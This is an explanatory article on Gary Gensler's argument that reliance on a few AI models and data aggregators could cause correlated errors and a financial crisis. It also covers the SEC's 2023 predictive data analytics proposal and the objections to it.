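# Gary Gensler's warnings that reliance on a few AI models could cause a financial crisis

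## The 2020 paper on deep learning and financial crises

Gary Gensler chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from April 2021 to January 2025. As chair, he warned repeatedly that thousands of financial firms might come to rely on a few artificial intelligence (AI) models or data suppliers, then all make the same mistake at once and cause a financial crisis. He had already made this argument as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, a 45-page paper from November 2020 written with his research assistant Lily Bailey. In an MIT course on financial technology in spring 2020, he also presented AI, together with machine learning and deep learning, as one of three major technologies in the field.

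The SEC enforces the US laws on stocks, bonds and other securities. It supervises broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves), investment advisers (firms that clients pay for investment advice), funds and trading platforms. Banks answer to the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators, and insurers answer mostly to the states. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which Gensler chaired from 2009 to 2014, oversees most futures and swaps markets. A company does not come under the SEC merely because it sells an AI model to financial firms. One model could therefore serve firms under every one of these regulators while none of them saw the whole pattern. In *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Gensler (2023) told the heads of the agencies that each generally regulates particular entities or activities, while dependence on a single model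 can run across all of them.

### Herding on a shared signal

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the whole financial system stops working properly. In a later speech, Gensler compared it to a fire that starts in one barn and engulfs a whole community. Regulators use micro-prudential rules to keep each firm sound and macro-prudential rules to keep the system stable, because the system can be unstable even when every firm in it has passed inspection.

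One way this can happen is through a monoculture, in which many firms depend on the same model or data, so one flaw affects them all. The term comes from farming, where one blight can destroy a whole field of a single variety. In markets, the result is herding, where many participants make the same decision at once. Sometimes they herd by copying one another, but two fund managers who have never heard of each other will also sell at the same time if they use the same risk model and its forecast worsens.

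Gensler's argument is mainly about firms acting on a shared signal, and much less about firms copying each other. Gensler (2023), in *“Isaac Newton to AI” Remarks before the National Press Club*, described actors "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". A base model, or foundation model, is a large general AI model on which other firms build applications. A data aggregator collects data from many sources and supplies it to many firms. Firms that act on a shared signal can move together without any of them knowing that they are part of a herd, whereas copying leaves evidence because one trade follows another.

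A short calculation shows why this matters. It is an illustration and does not come from Gensler. Suppose that N firms each estimate the value of the same asset. Each firm's error has variance s², and the errors of any two firms have correlation r. The variance of the sum of all the errors is Ns² + N(N − 1)rs². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

The term containing N shrinks as more firms join, but the term that is just r does not. With s = 1, the standard deviation of the average error is as follows.

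| Number of firms | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

When the errors are independent, a thousand firms' mistakes nearly cancel out, and a price that reflects their average opinion ends up close to the asset's value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand firms do no better than two independent ones, and going from ten firms to a thousand hardly helps. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the error in the average opinion about ten times as large as it would be with independent firms.

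Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), reach the same result in a more elaborate setting in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They study a fleet of AI agents that all run on one foundation model, and find that the fleet's expected shortfall (its average loss in the worst cases) stays above a fixed floor however many agents join. On whether r is above zero, Kim (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that two models on one leaderboard agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

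The arithmetic applies only to errors, since a thousand firms that all act on a correct signal do no harm by agreeing. Even a large average error only produces a wrong price. A wrong price leads to a crisis only when combined with something else, usually borrowed money and too little capital to absorb the losses.

### The five pathways

Deep learning is the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers to find patterns in data. Gensler and Bailey describe it as a "fundamental discontinuity" from earlier techniques and acknowledge that it could make finance more efficient, open it to more people and reduce some risks. But they expect its near-universal adoption to bring more uniformity, more interconnection between firms and wider gaps in regulation, and they describe five ways these could make the financial system fragile.

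It is a little unclear how confident Gensler and Bailey were, because they "hypothesize" in one passage that deep learning may raise systemic risk and conclude in another that it is likely to. No deep-learning crisis had occurred by 2020, so they reasoned from the properties of the technology and from earlier episodes. "Likely" is best read as their judgement.

The first pathway they discuss is data. Large datasets are expensive to assemble and become more valuable as they grow, so a few suppliers tend to prevail. Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance*, an account from MIT's business school, cites their example of traffic data, where Google Maps, Google Earth and Google's affiliate Waze dominate. Gensler and Bailey write that models that learn from the same data are likely to produce "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep". In the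 calculation above, common data raise r even if every firm builds its own model.

"Deep Learning and Financial Stability" also warns of a separate danger, a single point of failure. Its example is US mortgage data, which Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, came to dominate by buying MERS (an electronic registry of who holds which loan), Ellie Mae (software for making loans) and Simplifile (electronic filing of property documents). If such a supplier goes down or sends out corrupted records, all its customers have problems at the same time, no matter which models they use or how good those models are.

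According to the paper, as quoted in Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis*, data from internet use, wearable devices, vehicle sensors and smartphones does not go back far enough to span "even a single, complete financial cycle", the long swing of credit and asset prices from boom to bust and back. A lender that trains a model on such data may have no slump in its training set, and its competitors may not either. This is perhaps the most convincing part of the data argument, because it does not depend on a dominant supplier. Firms with entirely separate datasets would still share the blind spot if all the datasets began in the same good years.

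The next pathway is model design. Gensler and Bailey observe that few people have the training to build and manage deep learning models, and that those few have similar backgrounds. People who trained together also tend to work in similar ways, which the paper calls the "apprentice effect". Firms may therefore make the same design choices even if they share no code. The spread of base models has since added a more direct route, because firms now often adapt one large model to their own purposes. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) starts from the expectation that the adapted versions inherit the original's defects.

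Angelo Calvello, whose firm Rosetta Analytics invests with deep learning, rejects this pathway. In Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries* (2024), he argues that every model is unique because each manager makes scores of choices, such as which data to use, how to clean it, the type and size of network, and when to retrain. He sees the real monoculture in traditional quantitative funds, which he says all use variants of the same few decades-old formulas. He blames that sameness for the "quant quake" of August 2007, when many such funds lost money together within days.

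In *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a Bank of England staff paper, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) trained sets of deep learning models to predict credit card defaults and stock returns. Within each set, they kept the data the same and varied the settings, from the random starting point to the number of layers and neurons. The models' predictions were similar, though the explanations for them differed. This counts against Calvello's claim that design choices alone will keep models from behaving alike, although the design variations were subtle. It doesn't test his point about the choice of data, because the experiment held the data fixed. His 2007 example supports Gensler's argument more than it weakens it, because similar models lost money together. Calvello and Gensler disagree about whether deep learning makes such losses more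 or less likely.

Regulation could contribute to a crisis in two opposite ways, one of which is too little oversight where it is needed. Gensler and Bailey expect lightly regulated financial technology start-ups to adopt deep learning faster than both big banks, which face stricter supervision, and small community lenders, which lack the resources. Business may then shift to the firms that regulators watch least.

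One of the paper's less obvious points is that rules can themselves make models more alike, a problem no regulator can avoid entirely. If a regulator specifies what an acceptable model looks like, firms will build that model or rent one from a large provider with an excellent reputation. Renting is safer for any single compliance department but worse for the financial system. Requiring firms to explain their models has a similar effect, because it narrows the range of models they can defend to their supervisors.

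In algorithmic coordination, models at different firms respond to one another, or even communicate, and settle on the same strategy as they optimise their results, without needing a shared signal. Regulators might discover this only afterwards, because they cannot readily explain what a deep learning model is doing even when they can examine it. Gensler and Bailey point to flash crashes, in which prices collapse and recover within minutes, and note a hypothesis that herding among high-speed trading programs is partly responsible. This is weak support, because they present the explanation only as a hypothesis and the programs were mostly much simpler than deep learning models.

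The last pathway is user interfaces, which could cause herding among customers. Many banks and start-ups use chatbots and automated advisers. If the software behind them becomes standard, large numbers of people may get the same advice on the same day and move into or out of a whole class of assets together. Advice that is honest and suitable for each customer could still be destabilising when a million customers follow it. The SEC's 2023 proposal addressed a separate problem, the conflict of interest that arises when a chatbot steers customers toward whatever earns its owner the most.

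### The comparison with 2008

Gensler and Bailey cite the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent because of the reliance on three credit rating agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. Much of the damage came through collateralised debt obligations, securities that banks made by pooling debts, many of them mortgage bonds, and selling claims on the pool ranked by seniority. Buyers worldwide relied on the agencies' ratings instead of examining the loans.

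The ratings failed together. Adelson and Gluck (2019), in *Systemic Risk & Amelioration*, reproduce S&P's count for residential mortgage securities, which many of those pools held. Of 3,430 ratings that began at AAA, the top grade, S&P had lowered 76.3% by the end of 2010, and 56.4% were in default or near it. Misjudging correlation was also a large part of the agencies' error. By the arithmetic in the table above, a senior claim on a pool of mortgages is safe as long as defaults are fairly independent, but defaults rose together when house prices fell nationwide.

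The comparison holds on the point most important to Gensler's case, because thousands of institutions relied on one outside judgement instead of their own and were wrong in the same direction. Regulators had encouraged this by writing credit ratings into their rules on capital and permitted investments, an earlier form of the regulation pathway.

The comparison with credit ratings is looser in other respects. The issuers of the securities paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous, and it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from that incentive and how much from concentration. An AI provider is usually paid by the firm that relies on the model. Everyone also sees the same rating, whereas firms that use the same base model add their own data and instructions. Their errors will therefore be less than perfectly correlated, though nobody knew in 2020 by how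 much. Bad ratings also did not cause the crisis alone. Banks had bought the securities with short-term borrowed money and had to sell them when the lenders withdrew it.

### Remedies that fall short

Gensler and Bailey propose remedies, listed most fully in a summary that Pedro Magalhães Batista wrote for Universität Hamburg in January 2021. Inside each firm, they want managers to map the data the whole institution depends on, keep models in good order and hold buffers against losses. They also want regulators to offer several ways of complying with a rule, so that compliance does not push every firm toward one design. For the system as a whole, they suggest stress tests, reviews that compare many firms at once, scrutiny of important outside suppliers, buffers across the network, and intervention after the fact.

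According to Axios, the simplest and possibly most effective response is extra capital for firms that use AI tools. This would help firms survive a shared mistake but wouldn't make one less likely. Another option is a "sniff test", in which a firm checks a deep learning result against an older linear model that people can understand. The Bank of England experiment gives this idea some support, since Kumar and colleagues found that simpler, transparent models were about as accurate as the deep learning ones and gave stable explanations. But if every firm ran the same linear check on the same data, they would have the check in common too.

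Gensler and Bailey judge these measures, even taken together, "insufficient to the task". The illustration above suggests one reason. A firm can test its own model to estimate s, the size of its own errors, but it cannot estimate r, which depends on what its competitors are using, and they have no reason to tell it. Measuring r requires looking across many firms, and in 2020 no US regulator could see how much the whole system depended on particular models or data suppliers.

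## The warnings Gensler gave as SEC chair, 2021 to 2025

Gensler kept making the argument for more than three years as SEC chair. The mechanism he described hardly changed, but his examples became more concrete and he began to say when the crisis might come. For a few months in 2023, he sounded almost certain that it would.

### Early remarks and a series of dates

In October 2021, six months into the job, Gensler told lawyers and accountants that new forms of data analysis raised problems of conflicts of interest, bias and systemic risk. On systemic risk, he warned that deep learning could encourage herding into certain datasets, providers or investments, and compared this with the rush into subprime mortgages before 2008 and into internet stocks during the dot-com bubble (Gensler, 2021, *Prepared Remarks at SEC Speaks*). He had already asked his staff for recommendations on conflicts of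 interest, the subject of the 2023 proposal, but he announced no such work on systemic risk.

Gensler first suggested years for the crisis at an MIT summit announced two months before ChatGPT came out (insideHPC, *MIT AI Policy Forum Virtual Summit Sept. 28 to Explore Challenges*, 2022). According to Vereckey's *SEC's Gary Gensler on how artificial intelligence is changing finance*, he saw a risk that "the crisis of 2027 or the crisis of 2034" would stem from predictive data analytics, the SEC's term for techniques, including AI, that find patterns in data to predict or steer what investors do. In a Politico quotation that MIT News reproduced, he called reliance on OpenAI a "concentrated risk" and said that such a node could matter as much to the financial system as a stock exchange. But he told the same audience that finance did not need new rules specifically for AI.

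In May 2023, Gensler spoke at a conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. His prepared text, *Lessons from Mrs. O’Leary’s Cow*, is mostly about Treasury markets, clearing houses and funds, and AI comes near the end, among the more distant risks. He was much more specific when he took questions. Hoffman (2023), in *SEC's Gensler says AI will cause ‘the crisis of 2027'*, reports that Gensler imagined firms all relying on the same mortgage data aggregator, the same underwriting tool (software that decides who gets a loan) or the same sentiment analysis (software that gauges the market's mood).

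He set out his reasoning most fully on 17 July 2023, in a speech at the National Press Club that dealt only with AI. Two interviews followed in August. Bloomberg's headline was *Gensler Says AI Will Probably Spark Next Financial Meltdown* (Bloomberg Law, 2023). He told the New York Times, without the qualifier "probably", that AI "will be the center of future crises, future financial crises", according to *SEC Chair Gary Gensler predicts A.I. ‘will be the center of future crises’* (Morris and Daniel, 2023).

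| Date | Occasion | When he thought the crisis might come |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | MIT AI Policy Forum summit | 2027 or 2034 |
| May 2023 | Atlanta Fed conference | 2027 or 2032 |
| August 2023 | Bloomberg interview | 2028 or 2032 |
| September 2023 | Better Markets conference | 2028 or 2032 |
| October 2023 | Financial Times interview | Late 2020s or early 2030s |

He never explained where these years came from, and they are best not taken literally. He told Bloomberg about "the crisis of 2032 or 2028 or whatever", according to the fuller quotation in The Washington Times (2023).

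### "Nearly unavoidable"

Gensler's best-known statement comes from an interview with the Financial Times, which PYMNTS dates to Sunday, 15 October 2023. Today in the Markets' full copy of the article, *Gary Gensler urges regulators to tame AI risks to financial stability*, reports his view that "without swift intervention" an AI-triggered financial crisis within a decade was "nearly unavoidable". The article puts only "nearly unavoidable" in quotation marks, and the condition is the newspaper's paraphrase. The article later repeats the phrase without the condition, in a passage where Gensler attributes the near-inevitability to AI's "economics of networks".

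Some outlets reported the forecast without the condition, including Business Insider in *It is 'nearly unavoidable' that AI will cause a financial crash* (2023). Das (2023) omitted both the condition and the word "nearly" in Firstpost's *AI will lead to an unavoidable market crash, cause 'massive' financial crisis*. The Hill kept the condition in *AI-caused financial crisis ‘nearly unavoidable’ without regulation*. The Washington Times also kept it, but wrote that the crisis "will arrive" rather than that it was nearly certain.

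The condition makes the statement a call to act rather than a plain forecast, so a decade without a crisis would not refute it if regulators had acted. But the condition offers limited reassurance, because nobody had designed the intervention. A month earlier, in a conversation transcribed in Better Markets' *A Market Regulator’s View of Too-Big-To-Fail* (2023), Gensler had said he hated "to be one to raise a challenge without a solution".

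Gensler used his strongest words in interviews and kept to "may" in prepared speeches. He said at the National Press Club that AI "may play a central role" in later accounts of what caused a future crisis, and he repeated the point to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in December 2023 and at Yale in February 2024. The speeches are probably the better guide to his considered view, because he worded them more carefully than he could word an answer in an interview.

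On 17 January 2024, in a webinar held by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Gensler added a request for diversity in both models and data sources to his earlier warnings. He also called AI a "net positive" for efficiency and access in finance, according to FedScoop's *SEC Chair Gensler sounds alarm on risks of large AI-fueled financial models*. He regularly mentioned both benefits in his other speeches and never proposed keeping AI out of finance.

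In his Yale speech of 13 February 2024, which the SEC published as *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, Gensler described the 2013 film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his virtual assistant and learns that she is talking to 8,316 others. He asked his audience to imagine 8,316 financial institutions relying on one base model or data source in the same way. He used the comparison again in a short SEC video in October 2024, three months before he left office. In *Chair Gensler Comments on Systemic Risk in Artificial Intelligence*, a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, Lynn (2024) admitted that he had not really considered the danger until Gensler raised it.

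### The argument step by step

Put together, the speeches and interviews make an argument with four premises:

1. Scale and network effects will leave only a few base models and data aggregators.
2. Thousands of financial firms will build on them.
3. Those firms will get similar signals and act alike.
4. Rules aimed at single firms will miss the danger.

Gensler argued mainly by analogy that few suppliers would survive. At Yale, he counted one leading search engine, one leading retail platform and three leading cloud providers. He also described a mechanism at the National Press Club. When firms build applications on a base model, their use of it generates data that the model's owner uses to improve it, which attracts more firms. Smaller firms have little choice, he said at an event held by the news site The Messenger in December 2023. Landymore's *SEC Chair Warns AI “Herding” Could Drive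 Markets “Off an Inadvertent Cliff”* quotes him as saying, "A smaller asset manager can't build the big models." Among the largest cloud companies, Microsoft already had ties to OpenAI and Amazon to Anthropic, both leading AI developers, while Google had its own models.

The mechanism is plausible, but Gensler chose his analogies from markets that had already become concentrated, and many software markets have not. Three suppliers create a monoculture only if their models tend to be wrong together, and Kim's results suggest they often are. Vice pointed out at the time that open-source models existed, though most users relied on a few commercial ones. Open-source models would weaken the owners' market power more than they would weaken the monoculture, because lenders that download the same free model share its flaws, just as they would if they rented it.

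Evidence that thousands of firms were building on these models was thin in 2023. The figure of 8,316 comes from a film script. It would be about half of the industry Gensler described to Better Markets, which had about 14,000 investment advisers and 3,000 or so broker-dealers. Business Insider's article gives a fair picture of adoption that October. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Bank of America had banned staff from using ChatGPT at work. Morgan Stanley had just given its employees an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, but it was for looking up market information, which is very different from trading on a model's output.

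The FICO score, a credit score that many US lenders use, was a better example. Nelson (2023), in *SEC’s Gensler talks about ‘AI washing,’ related financial risks*, reports that Gensler cited it at the Messenger event as an existing monoculture in finance. It shows that lenders will rely on the same outside judgement, and that they can do so for decades without that score alone bringing down the financial system.

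Gensler cited the quant crisis of 2007 to show that firms with similar signals act alike. He told Better Markets that a number of hedge funds had in effect been using the same model, although "they weren't literally renting it from somebody". Such precedents establish that herding can be very damaging, but not that AI will increase it, since investors herded into subprime mortgages without deep learning. Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, whom Morris and Daniel quote, called using large language models to pick stocks "hopeless". If Jensen was right, these models posed less danger on trading floors than it seemed. But his remark doesn't address mortgage data and lending decisions, which Gensler used as examples as often as trading.

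Even if all four premises are true, they do not make a crisis "nearly unavoidable", because a crisis also requires a bad error and heavy borrowing. The reason Gensler gave the Financial Times was network economics, which supports expecting few suppliers but has little bearing on whether or when they will be wrong. He offered no probability model linking the small number of suppliers to the chance or timing of an error.

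For a financial crisis to be "nearly unavoidable", each premise, and then the bad error itself, must be close to certain. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five has a 90% chance of coming true within the decade, given that everything before it has. The chance of all five is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is alarming, but few people would call it nearly unavoidable. For a total of 95%, each would need a chance of about 99%.

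The forecast is also hard to test. Financial crises are common enough that predicting one within a decade is fairly safe, and Gensler himself said that nobody could repeal the business cycle. His main claim was about the cause. Once most firms use AI, an inquiry into any crisis will find AI somewhere. To support his claim, the inquiry would have to find that firms made the same mistakes together because they shared a model or a data source.

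### Why the SEC could not fix it alone

In the Financial Times interview, Gensler called the reliance of many institutions on one model a "horizontal" issue. Regulators could update their rules for each broker-dealer without addressing it, because the base model might be "sitting at one of the big tech companies", outside any financial regulator's authority. He conceded that the SEC's July 2023 proposal, which dealt with conflicts of interest at individual firms, did not solve this problem.

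The guidance that firms follow when they check their own models has the same limit. Gensler wanted it updated, but he told the National Press Club that this would mainly lower risk within individual firms, so regulators would also need macro-prudential measures. He was vague about what these should be. At Better Markets, he returned to the 2020 paper's idea of reviewing many firms at once, which he called a horizontal review. By January 2024, he thought even these reviews would probably not be enough, and he asked how regulators could "keep some diversity in the system".

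He did not say how, and it would probably be hard. Each firm has good reason to choose the best model it can get, and its own supervisor will usually approve. To keep several models in use, regulators might have to make the most popular one more expensive to use, or push some firms towards a model those firms consider second best. Either would visibly burden particular firms for everyone's benefit, which is difficult to defend before anything has gone wrong.

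Gensler thought Washington's regulators would have to work together in a new way, according to the summary of Politico's *SEC chair Gensler on AI's threat to Wall Street*. He told the Financial Times that he had raised the matter at FSOC, where the heads of the US financial regulators meet under the Treasury secretary, and at the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the world's large economies.

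Neither FSOC nor the Financial Stability Board had done much about the risk by the end of 2023. FSOC's annual report that December covered AI, but Gensler told the council that the problems it detailed (explainability, bias and accuracy) were at the micro level. He asked his colleagues to consider the whole system's dependence on particular models and data aggregators. According to Nelson, he said that the Financial Stability Board had AI on its agenda for 2024, and he declined to preempt whatever Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen might be planning at FSOC. The discussion continued after he left office, and in March 2026 his successor thanked FSOC for hosting a series of roundtables on AI (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*).

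FSOC's one strong power is to designate a company outside banking, or a utility such as a clearing house, as important to the whole financial system, which brings closer supervision. Gensler described this power at Better Markets without linking it to AI, although he could have made the link, since he had compared an AI supplier to a stock exchange in 2022. But Congress wrote the power for financial companies and financial infrastructure, and a technology company that only sells a model would not fit easily.

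### Objections at the time

The day after the Financial Times interview, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, replied with *Financial Stability and AI* (2023). It cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were hardly better than a coin flip, and an analysis of AI predictions that warned of overconfident experts. Gensler could have answered that his forecast was for less than ten years. The point about overconfidence is harder to answer, because he offered little support for calling a crisis "nearly unavoidable".

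The American Action Forum also argued that Congress had given the SEC no authority over general-purpose AI, and that his remarks looked like an attempt to expand the agency's power. This misreads him, because in the interview he had said the model makers were beyond financial regulators' reach and had called for work across agencies. The Forum also argued that in 2008 everyone was already using the "same model", a one-sided bet on housing, and that the SEC had let it happen. This is a fair criticism of the SEC's record, but in making it the Forum concedes Gensler's main point, that a shared model can bring down large institutions.

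Others suspected his motives. The Washington Times wrote that his tone grew more dire as the SEC looked for support for its proposed rule. It quoted a letter in which financial officers of 15 states complained that the agency had justified the rule with fears and no real-world examples. The timing fits that suspicion, but Gensler had published the argument in 2020, well before there was a rule to promote, and he said the rule would not prevent the crisis he feared. The officers' letter was about the rule and its costs to investors, but their demand for evidence would also apply to the systemic warning. In 2023, Gensler could have met that demand only with precedents from before the current generation of AI.

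The Financial Times' *How to prevent AI from provoking the next financial crisis*, an editorial that followed the interview, reports a more basic objection from critics, that the risks had existed for decades. Gensler partly agreed, since he often said that AI accentuated old problems. The editorial responds that a handful of very powerful companies make these systems, and that the systems' opacity makes it hard for firms and regulators to tell what data they depend on. It also mentions a 2021 failure at Amazon's cloud service that disrupted companies as different as a maker of robot vacuum cleaners and a dating app. The outage illustrates a single point of failure well, but it is a poor example of herding because customers notice at once when a cloud service stops working. A model that misjudges risk keeps producing answers, and its users may have no reason to doubt them until the losses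 arrive.

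## The 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics and its withdrawal

The SEC's main attempt under Gensler to regulate AI grew out of concern about trading apps. In January 2021, small investors using phone apps helped drive up the share price of GameStop, a video game retailer. Congress then held hearings that touched on how such apps influence their users. That August, the SEC asked for public comment on "digital engagement practices", which include notifications that prompt people to trade, marketing that varies by customer, and game-like features such as badges and leaderboards.

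The SEC received more than 2,300 comments before it proposed the rule, according to the proposing release, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023). A professional game designer wrote that trading apps had drawn him from value investing into day trading. An investor rights clinic at Pace University warned that price alerts lead people to trade more often than is good for them. The brokerage Robinhood argued that conflicts of interest are not new in finance and that investors can deal with them if firms disclose them properly.

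On 26 July 2023, the commissioners voted 3–2 to propose a rule, the law firm Ballard Spahr reported. Gensler said at the meeting that the rule addressed one of four areas his staff had recommended after the GameStop episode.

### What firms would have had to do

The proposal applied to all broker-dealers and all investment advisers registered with the SEC, whenever they used a "covered technology" in dealing with an investor. The SEC defined this as any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process" that predicts, guides or directs investors' behaviour or outcomes. A firm would have had to:

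1. find each covered technology that it used with investors, or could foreseeably use;
2. test the technology for conflicts of interest;
3. decide whether any conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's;
4. eliminate such a conflict or neutralise its effect;
5. write policies for all of this, review them at least once a year and keep records.

Under the proposal, a conflict existed whenever the technology took any interest of the firm into account. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC's New Rules on Use of Data Analytics by Broker-Dealers* points out that the SEC had previously also required that interest to be contrary to the customer's. But a firm had to act only on conflicts that put its own interest first, so the broad definition added more checking and record-keeping than restrictions on what firms could do.

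Firms usually handle a conflict of interest by disclosing it and getting the customer's consent. The SEC ruled this out because an app may contact its customers constantly, use a complex algorithm on huge amounts of data, and change its behaviour as it learns about each person. An accurate disclosure would be long and technical, and would need constant updating. A short one ("we may favour funds that pay us") would be easy to understand, but customers couldn't tell from it whether the firm's interest had changed the recommendation they received.

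### A robo-adviser that counts its own revenue

In the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, Gensler said that a conflict can arise if a robo-adviser (a program that recommends or manages investments) has an optimisation function that includes the firm's interest as well as the customer's. An optimisation function is the formula whose value a program tries to maximise.

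The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the SEC. Suppose a robo-adviser gives each fund a score equal to the customer's expected yearly return, after costs, plus w times the firm's yearly revenue from the fund. It then recommends the fund with the higher score.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's expected return | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Firm's revenue | 0.05% | 0.60% |
| Score if w = 0 | 6.000 | 5.600 |
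| Score if w = 0.5 | 6.025 | 5.900 |
| Score if w = 1 | 6.050 | 6.200 |

With w = 1, the program recommends fund B. On a $10,000 account, the customer can expect to earn $40 less in the first year than with fund A, and the firm earns $55 more. With w = 0.5, there is still a conflict as the SEC defined it, because the firm's revenue is in the formula, but the program recommends fund A. It recommends fund B only when w is above about 0.73.

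The firm could discover this by running the program with and without the revenue term and comparing the recommendations. The SEC suggested a similar method, A/B testing, which compares two versions that differ in one respect. The firm could then eliminate the conflict by deleting the term. Or it could perhaps neutralise the conflict's effect by keeping w so low that revenue never changed a recommendation, though it would have to check this for every pair of funds and every kind of customer.

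The SEC could cite its June 2022 settlement with Charles Schwab over a robo-adviser that the company advertised as having no fee. According to the SEC, the company had set the portfolios in advance to hold a certain share in cash because this guaranteed revenue for an affiliate, and it had not told customers about the conflict. The case shows that the harm was more than hypothetical, but it also helps the rule's critics, because the SEC brought it under existing law and alleged a failure to disclose. The scheme also did not need AI, since people had chosen the share of cash.

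### Why the rule would not have prevented a monoculture

The firm in the example would comply by deleting the revenue term. A thousand robo-advisers could all do this and still license the same model to forecast returns. If that model overestimated fund A's returns, they would all recommend the fund at the same time. None would be putting its own interest first, so the rule would not require any of them to change.

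The SEC's discussion of bad data shows that the proposed rule would have covered an error only if it favoured the firm. For example, the rule would have applied if an algorithm used outdated, higher costs for rival firms' funds and so favoured the firm's own. If the error favoured rivals' funds instead, customers would still get poor advice, but the SEC wrote that this would not be a conflict under the proposal, although firms' other duties would apply. An error shared across firms could harm the financial system regardless of whom it favoured.

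The SEC did not mention herding or systemic risk in the part of the release explaining why it wanted the rule, and Gensler did not mention them in his statement at the vote. In its announcement, the SEC (2023) did warn of harm "on a broader scale than previously possible", but this referred to the speed at which one firm's technology could reach a large audience, not to many firms making the same mistake. Gensler also separated the two problems in his Yale speech, where he treated conflicts of interest as a harm to individual investors and monoculture as a risk to the whole system.

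Gensler's critics did not always distinguish his warnings about AI and the economy from the proposed rule on conflicts of interest. The president of the Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents investment funds, introduced the rule in a speech by referring to Gensler's "major concerns" about AI and the broader economy (ICI, 2024). Mark Uyeda, one of the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, separated the two issues in the SEC's *Statement on the Proposals re: Conflicts of Interest*. He acknowledged concerns that AI could harm the integrity of markets, but objected that the rule instead dealt with conflicts of interest, which he said the SEC had already covered thoroughly.

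The rule might still have affected monoculture indirectly, in two opposite ways. Each firm would have had to document the main features of every covered technology it used with investors, including licensed technology. Examiners could have compared those descriptions to see which firms depended on the same model, which is close to the horizontal review that Gensler wanted. But having to test and document models might also have led small firms to replace their own tools with a well-documented one rented from a large supplier. Gensler and Bailey had feared in 2020 that regulation might have this effect.

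### The dissents and the industry's objections

The other dissenter was Hester Peirce, whose statement the SEC published as *Through the Looking Glass*. She accused the SEC of hostility to technology, arguing that a proposal it called technology-neutral would put particular technologies through "regulatory hazing". The SEC acknowledged in the release that the cost might lead some firms not to offer automated advice. Her complaint that the rule was too broad somewhat weakens the accusation of hostility, because a rule that would cover spreadsheets is not aimed only at AI. The burden would still have been heavier for AI, because a firm that could not explain how its model reached its results might have had to modify the model or stop using it.

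Peirce was most troubled by the SEC's rejection of disclosure, since US securities law assumes that informed investors can think for themselves. The SEC argued that when software adapts to each person's inclinations, a firm can't easily know whether customers have understood a conflict of interest. This argument is reasonable for prompts that vary by customer, but much weaker for a fixed conflict such as the one the SEC alleged at Schwab, which the firm could have disclosed in a few plain sentences.

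Both dissenters criticized the definition of covered technology. Uyeda called it "breathtakingly broad" and argued that it could include a desktop calculator or even an abacus. The SEC itself had said that it would include a spreadsheet model that recommends how to divide money between types of investment. The proposal did exclude chatbots that reset passwords and tools that only inform people, such as a page showing an account balance. It would also have let firms use simpler checks on simple tools, such as confirming that a spreadsheet didn't take the firm's revenue into account, but firms would still have had to check every such spreadsheet.

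Peirce doubted the SEC's estimates of that work. The SEC expected a firm with only simple covered technology to spend 25 hours at first and 12.5 hours a year afterwards, and a firm with complex technology to spend 350 hours and then 175 a year. If a firm had a hundred models, 350 hours would leave three and a half hours to find, test and document every conflict in each, which seems very little. Peirce asked how a firm could be confident that it had found one conflicted factor among thousands.

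The industry made similar objections. SIFMA (2023), which represents securities firms, called the requirements "unreasonable and unworkable" on the last day for comments. The Financial Services Institute's *Recent Predictive Data Analytics SEC Rule Proposal Could Have Chilling Effect* argued that the rule would override Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019 to make brokers act in retail customers' best interest when recommending investments. Uyeda saw the proposal as duplicating the 2019 rules and the guidance on advisers' duties that the SEC issued that year.

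Gensler answered that the 2019 rules leave a gap. Regulation Best Interest applies to recommendations, but an app can influence customers without recommending anything. He gave the example of an app that picks the colour of a prompt because a particular customer responds to it. Several respondents to the 2021 request had pointed to the same gap, including investor clinics and Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The law professor James Tierney also questioned whether the older rules were adequate, in an article in the comment file on the proposal (Tierney, 2023).

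Uyeda had anticipated this answer and said that if there was a gap, the SEC should have written a narrower rule to fill it. This is probably the best objection anyone made to the proposal, because it holds even if one accepts the SEC's strongest reason for acting.

Peirce also asked whether the SEC had the authority to regulate brokers' interactions with customers when the brokers make no recommendation. The SEC relied on two provisions that Congress added in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, section 211(h) of the Investment Advisers Act and section 15(l) of the Securities Exchange Act. These provisions allow it to restrict "certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes", wording that is not limited to recommendations. The Financial Services Institute argued separately that the SEC's analysis was too poor to satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs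 how federal agencies make rules.

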